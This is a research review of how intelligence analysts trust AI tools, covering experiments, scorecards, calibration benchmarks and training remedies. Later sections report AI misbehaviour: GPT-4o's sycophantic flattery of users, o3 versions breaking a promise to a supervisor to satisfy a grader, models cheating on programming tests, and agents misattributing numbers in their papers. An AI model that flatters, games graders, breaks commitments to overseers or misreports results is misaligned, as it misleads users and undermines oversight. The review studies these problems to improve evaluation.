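For his third experiment, Hood recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished. They averaged about eight years' experience. Each analyst counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images that also contained similar cars, such as hatchbacks. Two other analysts had worked out the right answers beforehand, agreeing on 92% and settling the rest by discussion.

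The analysts also saw a count from a simulated AI. Hood drew this number at random from a range centred on the right answer, so the AI was right on average but could be far off on any one image. About half of the analysts saw only the number. The others saw a table of six statistical models, each with an estimate and several measures of how well it fitted the data. They had to find the best-fitting model and read off its estimate.

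Analysts who saw the table gave counts that were off by 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 for those who saw only the number. Hood calls the table a more explainable recommendation, but its figures were artificial and did not show which cars the AI had counted, so an analyst could not have used it to spot a hatchback that the AI had mistaken for a sedan. The table may have helped because it took effort to read, much as forced checking makes people pause before they accept an answer.

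The fourth experiment tested whether people do better when they can choose how much detail they see. Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA, who counted the spelling and grammar mistakes in four passages. All learned about both formats. Half could choose a format, and Hood assigned one to the rest. The table shows the average error in their counts.

| | Number only | Detailed table |
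|---|---|---|
| Assigned a format | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Chose a format | 3.4 | 3.5 |

People did worst when they had to use the number alone. Those who chose it did about as well as those who used the detailed table. Hood concludes that letting people choose may matter more than adding explanation. However, the group that had to use the detailed table made the smallest errors, and choice had no significant effect on accuracy across both formats. An agency that gave everyone the detailed table might therefore do just as well as one that let people choose.

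Choice had a much larger effect on whether people finished. Of the 62 who could choose, 55 completed the task, compared with 28 of the 62 who could not. Hood treats the higher completion rate as a sign of engagement, and it is a good reason to offer a choice in a tool that analysts are free to ignore.

The dropouts also make the accuracy results harder to interpret. Only 14 people finished in each assigned-format group, and nobody knows how the 34 who left would have done. If the least careful people left, those groups look more accurate than they should, and choice may help more than it appears to in the table. Choice may help less if careful people left because the assigned format annoyed them. People in the other half also sorted themselves into groups by choosing a format. Of the 55 who finished, 38 picked the number alone, perhaps because they were confident they could count without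 help.

### What analysts said about their reliance

Hood compared how much his professional participants said they relied on the AI with how close their answers were to the AI's, and the two did not match. The editors and business analysts who could choose a format rated their reliance at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for those who could not, but their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's. Among the imagery analysts, those who saw only the number reported slightly more reliance than those who saw the table (3.7 compared with 3.4), again with no significant difference in how close their answers were to the AI's. The monograph's opening summary links greater reported reliance to the detailed format, but the data in both experiments show the opposite.

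These results compare groups, so they do not show whether the people who reported relying on the AI most were the ones who relied on it most. The questionnaire covered opinions of the AI as well as behaviour. A participant who counted every car herself could still agree with one item that the AI was "a reliable source of information" and with another that someone would do well to rely on it.

Closeness to the AI's answer is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose an image contains 20 sedans and the AI reports 21. An analyst who ignores the AI and correctly counts 20 is only 1 away from its answer, so she appears to rely on it heavily. A colleague who first counts 10, then raises his answer to 16 because of the AI, is 5 away, so he appears independent. Hood could have told them apart by recording each person's count before showing the AI's, as Ahn and colleagues did with their speed-dating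 forecasts. His results are a good reason not to measure reliance with a questionnaire, but they are weaker evidence that the analysts' actual reliance stayed the same.

### A scorecard based on analytic standards

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) proposes judging AI tools by the rules that American analysts already follow. An agency could use the scorecard, known as MAST, to assess which tool deserves its analysts' trust before choosing one. MAST rates a tool from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the nine tradecraft rules in the US analytic standards. It grew out of a 2019 programme in which government and private-sector staff worked together.

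| Criterion | What the rater considers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the tool identifies the sources and methods behind its results |
| Uncertainty | Whether it indicates how uncertain a result is, and why |
| Distinguishing | Whether users can tell its results from the underlying data |
| Alternatives | Whether it offers and assesses other plausible results |
| Relevance | Whether the results meet the user's needs |
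| Logic | Whether the reasoning is clear and sound |
| Consistency | Whether it explains changes from earlier results |
| Accuracy | Whether its judgments are accurate and precisely stated |
| Visualisation | Whether its graphics make the results clearer |

For example, a tool that summarises news reports could earn a "good" for distinguishing if it linked each summary to the original reports and came with documents explaining how its developers chose the data and model. It would do poorly on alternatives if it gave only one summary of confused and incomplete material.

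The scorecard gives developers and analysts a shared vocabulary, and analysts already know the rules behind it. But a tool can satisfy most of the criteria and still often be wrong. Even the guidance on accuracy mainly concerns how a judgment is expressed, such as whether it states the likelihood and timing of an event. Without known answers to compare with the tool's output, a rater can judge how clear the output is but not how often it is right, so a high total score doesn't show that the tool is reliable.

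### Higher scores and the quality of the work

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether tools that score well on the scorecard also earn more trust and lead to better work. They built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score high and one designed to score low.

The first tool, Facewise, compares two photographs and judges whether they show the same person. The researchers tested it with 146 US airport security officers, who each checked 80 pairs of faces. Half the pairs were hard, and most of the hard ones came from a database of siblings. For each pair, the officers gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. In the high-scoring version, they also saw the AI's confidence, a warning when its uncertainty was high, and a page with details about the AI and the photographs used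 to train it.

The second tool, READIT, summarises and groups documents. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to find a terrorist threat in a collection of fictional news reports, some deliberately misleading, and write a 250-word report. Four researchers scored each report by how closely it matched the true story. The high-scoring version added clusters of related topics, a timeline that users could filter, access to the original documents and a page about how the tool worked.

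*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team designed READIT. They set a target rating for each criterion, listed features that might achieve it and showed online participants a video of an early version. They dropped that version, which analysed social media, partly because they had no suitable data, and rebuilt the tool around an existing set of fictional news reports.

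In the results below, the scorecard total runs from 9 to 36 because participants rated each criterion from 1 to 4.

| Measure | Facewise, low | Facewise, high | READIT, low | READIT, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total | 21.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Trust, general questionnaire | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Trust, questionnaire on performance, process and purpose | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
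| Correct face matches | 75% | 77% | – | – |
| Score for the written report | – | – | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The designers succeeded in raising the scores. Trust was higher too, but less consistently. Among the officers, the difference was significant on the general questionnaire but not on the other. Among the analysts, the overall difference was not significant on either questionnaire, although those with the high-scoring version gave significantly higher answers to questions about the tool's purpose. They also found its output more credible.

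Neither high-scoring version led to significantly better work. The officers took about 13 seconds per pair with their high-scoring version and 11 with the other. Judging from the published averages, the gain in accuracy is unlikely to exceed 4 or 5 percentage points and could be zero. The analysts with the high-scoring version took about ten minutes longer on average, according to Cohen and colleagues, and their reports scored slightly lower. That comparison is very imprecise because it included only 23 analysts. The data are compatible with reports anywhere from two points worse to one point better, on a measure where the average was about three.

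Officers rated the high-scoring version of Facewise more accurate than the other version (2.8 out of 4 compared with 2.4), although both used the same face-matching algorithm. They were responding to the information that version displayed about the algorithm. Someone who used the officers' scorecards to choose between two tools could easily pick the one with the worse model because it had a better interface.

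The test was also somewhat circular. Salehi and colleagues built features to satisfy each criterion, then showed participants a description of the relevant feature as they rated that criterion. They reply that the test is still a reasonable first check that the scorecard measures what it should, because users gave the ratings, not the designers. Scorecard ratings did correlate with trust, accounting for 31% to 37% of the variation among officers and about 60% among analysts. But each participant filled in all the questionnaires after the same session, so someone who liked the tool could have rated it highly on everything.

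Salehi and colleagues did not examine whether trust matched the tools' performance, though Facewise would have been a good test case. Its algorithm was right about 60% of the time on hard pairs and more than 95% of the time on easy ones. An officer with well-calibrated trust would have followed it on easy pairs and examined the hard ones much more closely. On the full set, the algorithm alone would have been right about 78% of the time, at least as often as the officers who worked with it. Officers could have beaten it by recognising the hard pairs and judging those well themselves.

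### Analysts' opinions of a reasoning tool

Some tools help analysts reason about evidence instead of giving them answers. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes one such tool, CISpaces, developed with professional analysts. An analyst maps claims and the evidence for and against them, and the software works out which explanations remain consistent. It also records where each piece of information came from. In the paper's example, people in a city have fallen ill, and one explanation assumes that emergency workers are using local water. The record shows that the report behind this assumption is a year old, so the software drops the explanation.

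Six British and American analysts who had not helped design the tool watched a ten-minute video about it and answered 52 questions. Most of their ratings were favourable. They agreed that it could make analysis more robust and that they might use it, and one called its support for tracing sources unique. Another pointed out that a single piece of information often reaches analysts in several forms and looks like several independent reports. Tracing each report to its origin could help prevent such false corroboration.

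They also expected it to slow them down. One thought drawing the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold". Several thought it would be more useful for long-term analysis than for urgent work.

These opinions are useful for design, but the analysts had never used the tool, and nobody tested whether it improved their conclusions. Toniolo and colleagues also modelled which opinions predicted an intention to use it. In their model, analysts who expected better output found the tool slightly less useful, an odd result that the researchers attributed to the tiny sample. The READIT experiment is a reason for caution about the favourable ratings, because its analysts found the more informative version more credible but did not write better reports with it.

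### Confidence when data are scarce

An informal trial at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which an agency official described in 2020, compared how losing evidence affected the confidence of people and a machine. Four analysts and a machine-learning system judged whether a particular ship was in US waters. With data from the ship's tracking transponder, they all concluded that it was. The agency then removed the tracking data, leaving mostly social media posts and other public reports that mentioned the ship. Confidence fell for all of them, but the system's fell more than the analysts' did.

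The machine's caution may have been sensible, since public reports can be outdated or copied from one another. But a trial with one ship cannot show who was better calibrated. If the ship was in US waters, the more confident analysts were closer to the truth. A proper test would check the machine's and the analysts' estimates against the known positions of many ships.

### Professionals and the public

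In experiments on both professionals and the public, features that made people think better of an AI system often failed to improve their work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone, and the airport officers also fit this pattern. Despite their training in checking faces, they did not outperform the algorithm, although the experiment had no comparison group of officers working without the algorithm.

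Detailed output seems to have helped Hood's analysts more than explanations usually help the public. Expertise is one possible reason, because a person who can already count cars in a satellite image can more easily question a count. But Hood's detailed table was unlike the explanations in most other experiments, and his online workers did a different task from his analysts. Researchers would have to give both groups the same images and advice to separate the effect of expertise from that of the table.

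They would also have to count how often professionals accept wrong advice. Neither Hood nor Salehi and colleagues report this, so their results do not show whether professionals accept fewer wrong findings than the public does.

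## Tests of whether AI systems report their own reliability accurately

An operator who judges findings by a system's own signals, such as confidence scores and citations, needs those signals to be accurate. Participants in the census experiment by Zhang and colleagues had well-calibrated scores. Users of language models often do not have such scores, although some current models are much better calibrated than others.

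### Stated confidence and accuracy

The simplest test is to ask a model questions with known answers and have it state how likely each answer is to be right. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* does this with 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its calibration error combines the gaps between confidence and accuracy into one figure in percentage points, giving large gaps extra weight. When the test came out, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had errors above 80. The leading model now gets 55% right with an error of 39, the same error it would have if it claimed 94% confidence in every answer. Users cannot judge from accuracy alone which model's stated confidence is more reliable, since two other models each get about 46% right but have errors of 20 and 51.

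The test probably makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions, because its designers kept only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. A test containing only those 100 questions would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The designers didn't use newer models to select the questions, but those models may still make some of the same mistakes.

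In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 new multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser.

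That does not prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. But a perfectly calibrated model cannot score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, must have been miscalibrated. Its stated confidence was either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers.

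Models can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) subtracts the percentage of factual questions a model gets wrong from the percentage it gets right, so declining neither raises nor lowers the score. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% right and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined most of the rest.

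When Fable 5.1 gave an answer, it was right about three times in four, while Carbon was right more than nine times in ten. An analyst who will check everything might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more correct answers in total, but a watch officer with no time to check would be safer with Carbon. Both are well ahead of the models of November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best scored only slightly above zero on an easier version of the test.

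### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well the stated confidence of 33 models distinguished right answers from wrong ones on 1,500 exam questions. The AUROC, where 0.50 is chance, ranged from 0.50 for a very small model to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also varied by subject, averaging 0.75 on applied and professional questions and about 0.66 on natural science and formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 overall, but its score was 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on science, which is no better than chance.

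When Cacioli split the questions in half, most individual models' strengths and weaknesses were not consistent across the two halves. An intelligence service would therefore need to test a particular model with many questions on its own subjects to learn where the model's confidence is informative, and to ask for confidence in the same way as its analysts do. In a separate test, 20 of the models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and their results did not predict at all how informative their confidence percentages were.

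A new version of a model can improve its AUROC by becoming less confident in its mistakes or by correcting confident ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average confidence of 81% in the mistakes it shared with Opus 4.1, down from 89% for the older model. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident mistakes, but its average confidence in the new mistakes it introduced was 91%. Users of Gemma 4 will see fewer errors, but the model's confidence will do little to help them spot the ones that remain.

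The testing software can produce false results. In the first version of Cacioli's study, the software entered a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in a model's reply. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 answers from one OpenAI model, whose AUROC appeared to be 0.53. Without those 50s, the AUROC was 0.80.

Developers can reduce overconfidence by rescaling a model's confidence scores, but this does little for discrimination, the scores' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The 2026 paper *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an image task on which GPT-4.1 was 97% confident on average and right 53% of the time. It reports that rescaling lowered the model's average confidence to 53%, but AUROC, a measure of discrimination, stayed low, going from 0.64 to 0.62.

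Asking a model the same question several times may be a better test of its reliability than asking how confident it is. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers had similarly small calibration errors, of about 0.04. But agreement did more than twice as well on a measure of how far accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The two results came from partly different questions. Repetition also cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

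### How training affects confidence

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further to be useful. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this further training, which makes their calibration worse even as accuracy improves. One reason is that most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing improves a model's expected score even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another reason, which is that the software used to score answers during training often gives higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

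Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a remedy. Developers commonly train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. Usually the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence:

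reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that reports 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while one that reports 100% scores 0.20. In general, a model that reports the true probability p scores p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately.

The researchers trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions.

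| Training | Right, trained task | Calibration error | AUROC | Right, other tasks | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error equalled its share of wrong answers on both kinds of task, as it would if the model always claimed certainty. Its calibration improved on the trained task only because it got more answers right. With the penalty, the model was about as accurate and far better calibrated, but its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was still 21 percentage points. The method also requires questions with known answers, which intelligence services often lack.

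Other experiments find that training models by rewarding only correct answers encourages overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36 as a small model learned to solve mathematics problems. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared this kind of training with training models to imitate correct examples. Imitation improved accuracy less but led to much better calibration.

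Models may contain information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to follow this signal substantially reduced the error in it. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have.

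### Citations and figures in written reports

Citations let analysts check a report without relying on the model's confidence, but only if the cited sources support the sentences. A 2023 audit of AI search engines found full support for only about half of the sentences. The most detailed recent evidence concerns numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied scientific papers by nine AI agents, each of which had run its own experiments and left a complete set of files. They traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand.

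Of these 256 numbers, 45 were settings or other figures that weren't results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result the paper described, 47 were real numbers from the wrong place, and 6 had no source in the files. These counts do not show how often the papers were wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, they estimate that about 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

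One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra work in a quantum computation, but in the agent's files that figure was the number of seconds a step took. Other papers reported a single run as the average of three, or presented an old method's result as the new method's. A similar error in an intelligence report would be to say that a brigade has 40 launchers when the cited document gives that figure for a different brigade.

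A checker that only looks for the number would find "40" in the document and approve the sentence. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, such a check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also missed 88% of the numbers that the researchers had altered slightly to make them wrong, because the files contained so many values that the altered numbers still matched something.

Their own checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries up to ten nearby false values and approves the number only if it fits better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were properly supported. However, it approved only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were also correct, so an analyst who treated every unapproved number as an error would reject many correct results.

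Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the human checkers, made the opposite trade-off. It recognised nearly all the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Among the numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both Claude and the checker approved 52, and 51 of those approvals were correct. A service could occasionally spot-check the numbers that both approve and have people examine the rest.

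AI reviewers may also be too lenient if they check only the main results. Papers by Opus 5.5 did well with the first AI judge, but the checker could approve only 14% of their numbers, compared with 76% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge looked mainly at a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 reported correctly. Results also depended on the judge: on 30 of the papers, the first judge passed 6 for integrity and a second AI judge passed 12.

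These agents left files with labelled results, but intelligence sources are often prose, where software has more trouble telling which unit or date a number belongs to. Even a correctly attributed number can be false if the source was mistaken or lying.

### Image detectors in new conditions

An image detector can be accurate and well calibrated in its developer's tests but not elsewhere, because some of the visual patterns it learned to associate with a label may have nothing to do with the object. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known system for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Similarly, if most launchers in the training images stood on bare ground, a detector may have learned to rely on their sharp shadows, which trees break up.

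A different sensor produces a different image of the same scene. Another satellite may have coarser pixels, view the scene from a lower angle or record different wavelengths, and radar records reflected radio waves instead of light. A change of target causes a further problem. A detector with a fixed list of labels must either ignore a new type of vehicle or label it as the most similar type on the list.

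The scores become unreliable for the same reason. A detector learns to score images from its training examples, and an ordinary score does not measure whether conditions have changed. An unfamiliar lorry that resembles a launcher can therefore get a score of 0.9. If only 60 of every 100 findings with that score are right over snowy woodland, the score is 30 percentage points too high there.

With enough labelled woodland images, the developer can lower a score of 0.9 to 0.6 for that terrain. As with GPT-4.1, this corrects the average but doesn't identify which 60 findings are right. It also doesn't help with launchers the detector missed, which have no score to correct. Retraining on woodland images could help with both problems, but the developer would need examples of the enemy's equipment in the new setting.

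Developers can estimate the likely loss in performance by leaving a whole terrain, sensor or vehicle type out of the training data and then testing the detector on it. Setting aside random images is more common, but it makes the test too easy because pictures from the same satellite pass may end up in both the training and test sets. Even the harder test gives only a rough idea of performance in the next unfamiliar place, which may differ from the training data in other ways.

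### How approval becomes agreement

Feedback from users can make a system's signals less reliable over time. Suppose analysts give each of a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If nobody checks whether the answers are true, each round favours whatever earns approval.

This can go wrong even when analysts prefer the truth. In the following invented example, they approve of true answers more often than false ones, but they also like answers that agree with them.

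| Share of answers approved | Agrees with the analyst | Contradicts the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 80% | 50% |
| False answer | 60% | 20% |

If the analysts' own views are right 70% of the time, a chatbot that always tells the truth will win approval for 71% of its answers, compared with 74% for one that always agrees with the analysts. Training on ratings therefore favours the chatbot that always agrees, even though it is right only 70% of the time.

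In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly users at 500 million. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept such behaviour in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account cannot show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

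OpenAI's update passed the company's standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it three days later. User ratings were part of both the training and the trial, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to get good ratings in the trial.

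Clicks can have a similar effect on which reports an analyst reads. Stray's *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023) considers systems that select reports for analysts without waiting for a query. An analyst is more likely to click on a report near the top of the list or on a subject that already interests her. The system treats the click as a sign that the report is valuable and shows her more like it. As she reads more reports that fit her theory, she may become surer of it and click on more of them. If the system also learns from her colleagues' clicks, the whole team's reading can narrow.

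Stray's most important point for intelligence is that the loop can extend to collection, because analysts help decide what information to gather next. If two borders have equal numbers of launchers, but early clicks lead a service to give one of them 70% of the satellite passes, that border will produce about 70% of the sightings, which will seem to justify the choice. Stray compares this with an account of intelligence before the Iraq war by Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer. Pillar argued that policymakers kept urging the agencies to look in the same places, and that the resulting pile of reports made the threat there seem bigger than it was.

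The evidence for such loops comes mainly from simulations, which generally assume that people's preferences shift towards whatever they have seen. In studies where people gave up social media for several weeks, the effects on polarisation were mixed. The danger is plausible, but its size is unknown because Stray offers no measurements from intelligence agencies.

### Models that learn to please a grader

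Developers can replace users' ratings with an automated grader that scores the model's work, but the model may then learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by teaching models different things about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, before any safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing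 a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. A second test, in which models could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. In related tests of programming style, conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, had only slightly more effect on behaviour late in training than early on. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, and that later versions had not simply absorbed the documents better.

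The researchers studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results do not show how the released o3 behaves, but they suggest that a model could be candid about its uncertainty in a test because it expects a reward for candour, and less candid in work it does not expect anyone to grade. Many intelligence judgments are never checked, so good test results may not carry over to them.

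### Remedies for biased feedback

Letting users adjust the system is the simplest remedy, but Stray notes that few people change such settings and most rarely notice their own bias. He proposes that trained reviewers rate a sample of the system's output with an existing scale based on the American analytic standards. A second model could then learn to predict those ratings for every report, much as YouTube and Facebook predict users' answers to surveys. This would give the system a better target than clicks. But, like the MAST scorecard, the scale does not measure how often the analysis is right, and the second model would become another grader whose scores the system learns to raise.

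After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for excessive agreement, let behavioural problems block a release and give more weight to expert testers. Its account includes no results showing whether these measures work. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their method as a warning during training. In a check on models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, the grader's supposed preferences shifted one model's behaviour by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method could alert developers to a problem but would not fix it. Højmark and colleagues also warn that adding more varied training tasks may not be enough, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will still get high rewards.

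The best-tested remedy, from Damani and colleagues, rewards a model for being right and for stating its confidence accurately. This removes the incentive to agree with a mistaken user wherever the developer knows the true answer. Ratings can still help find faults, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a service would do better to train on findings it has checked independently than on ratings, and to keep a separate set of checked findings only for testing.

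## Interviews and exercises with analysts and decision-makers

Operators rarely see the results of tests like these. They judge a system by using it and listening to colleagues, while decision-makers often have only what their briefers tell them. Researchers have asked both groups what changed their trust in AI, and have watched senior officials discuss AI-based intelligence in an exercise. These studies deal with real work that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce, but they did not measure whether people's trust matched the reliability of their tools.

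### Incidents in which analysts gained or lost trust

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) interviewed 29 people who collect, process or analyse intelligence and had worked for various US military and intelligence organisations. They used the critical incident technique, asking participants to describe specific events that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool instead of asking for general opinions. They then noted which factors known to influence trust appeared in each of the 30 incidents described. Explainability and performance came up most often, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

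In 2021, Dorton and Harper published nine early stories from naval intelligence in *Trustable AI*. In the table, "explainability" means whether users understood what the system was doing and why, and "utility" means whether it helped them do their job.

| Factor | Four stories of gaining trust | Five stories of losing trust |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Utility | 3 | 3 |
| Colleagues' endorsement | 2 | 0 |
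| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |

On an aircraft carrier training off Virginia, a junior watchstander reported an aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, but the watchstander did not know this and took the label as a firm identification.

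The officer stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and the whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain his or her trust. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat in the meantime. The distrust was probably too broad, since the mistake came from one unfamiliar setting and was weak evidence about the section's other work.

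A signals collector in another story judged more accurately when to trust the system. The collector had learned that it was good at drawing attention to signals but poor at identifying them, and used it only for the first purpose.

Such stories may help explain why intelligence staff value explainability so highly, even though explanations rarely made people's answers more accurate in experiments. Participants in those experiments mostly received explanations of one finding at a time. The naval staff often took explainability to mean general knowledge of a system, such as how it labels contacts, what data it uses and where it is weak. This is closer to the training on known failures that helped people find traffic lights in noisy images.

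However, the method misses people who relied on a faulty tool and never found out, because they have no incident to report. Participants also chose memorable events and explained them afterwards, so their accounts may leave out influences they didn't notice, such as a persuasive display. The counts show which factors people remember as important, not how often each one leads them to accept a wrong finding.

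### How other people affect a user's trust

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents for ways people other than the user had affected the user's trust. He found 27, sometimes more than one in one incident.

| What affected the user's trust | Number |
|---|---|
| Whether other users or experts helped develop the system | 10 |
| How other people labelled or supplied its data | 7 |
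| Independent confirmation of its findings | 4 |
| Colleagues who could no longer recognise its errors | 2 |
| Colleagues who misused its output | 2 |
| Technical help during use | 1 |
| No way to report problems to developers | 1 |

Participants trusted a tool more when they knew users or subject experts had helped design it, and less when they knew users had been left out. One blamed a tool's failure on developers who understood the mathematics but not what the users were trying to achieve. In these ten cases, participants were reacting to other people's involvement, so the cases do not show that helping to develop a system makes a person's own trust more accurate.

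The complaints about data were closer to evidence of unreliability. One participant described a labelling project in which analysts of uneven ability had to label every item and could not answer "I don't know" or record how sure they were. If 20 of 100 training images are too blurred to judge, and the analysts guess those correctly half the time, ten labels will be wrong. If developers label their test images in the same way, even a perfect detector will appear to make ten mistakes, and one that has learned the analysts' errors could get a higher score.

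Independent confirmation is even better evidence because it concerns an actual finding. One participant's trust grew when another intelligence cell confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. Dorton found no case in which an outside source contradicted the AI and trust fell. Users who hear mainly about successes will overestimate a tool.

Only two of the effects concerned direct contact with the people who maintain a system. One participant trusted a tool more because someone across the hallway could fix it quickly. Another lost trust because colleagues could only commiserate, and nobody knew how to reach the developers. Quick repairs are a good reason to depend on a tool whose faults are easy to see, but they do not help when the tool misses a launcher and nobody notices. Two cases are very little evidence about whether working with developers improves operators' judgment.

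Dorton himself doubts that all 27 effects are about trust. He writes that some may be about how well a tool suits the work, and that complaints about other people's data may really be about poor performance.

### Whether users' involvement is evidence of reliability

Learning that colleagues helped build a tool should raise an analyst's trust only if good tools are more likely than bad ones to have had such help. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

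P(users helped | good tool) / P(users helped | mediocre tool)

Suppose an analyst thinks a new detector is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 70% of the time. If users helped to build 60% of good detectors and 40% of mediocre ones, learning that users helped to build this one should raise her estimate of the chance that it is good from 50% to 60%. A record of 18 correct findings out of 20 is about 10 times as likely from a good detector as from a mediocre one, and should raise her estimate from 50% to 91%. If every programme invites a few analysts to a workshop so that it can advertise their involvement, that involvement is equally common for good and mediocre detectors, so learning about it may reassure her but should not change her estimate.

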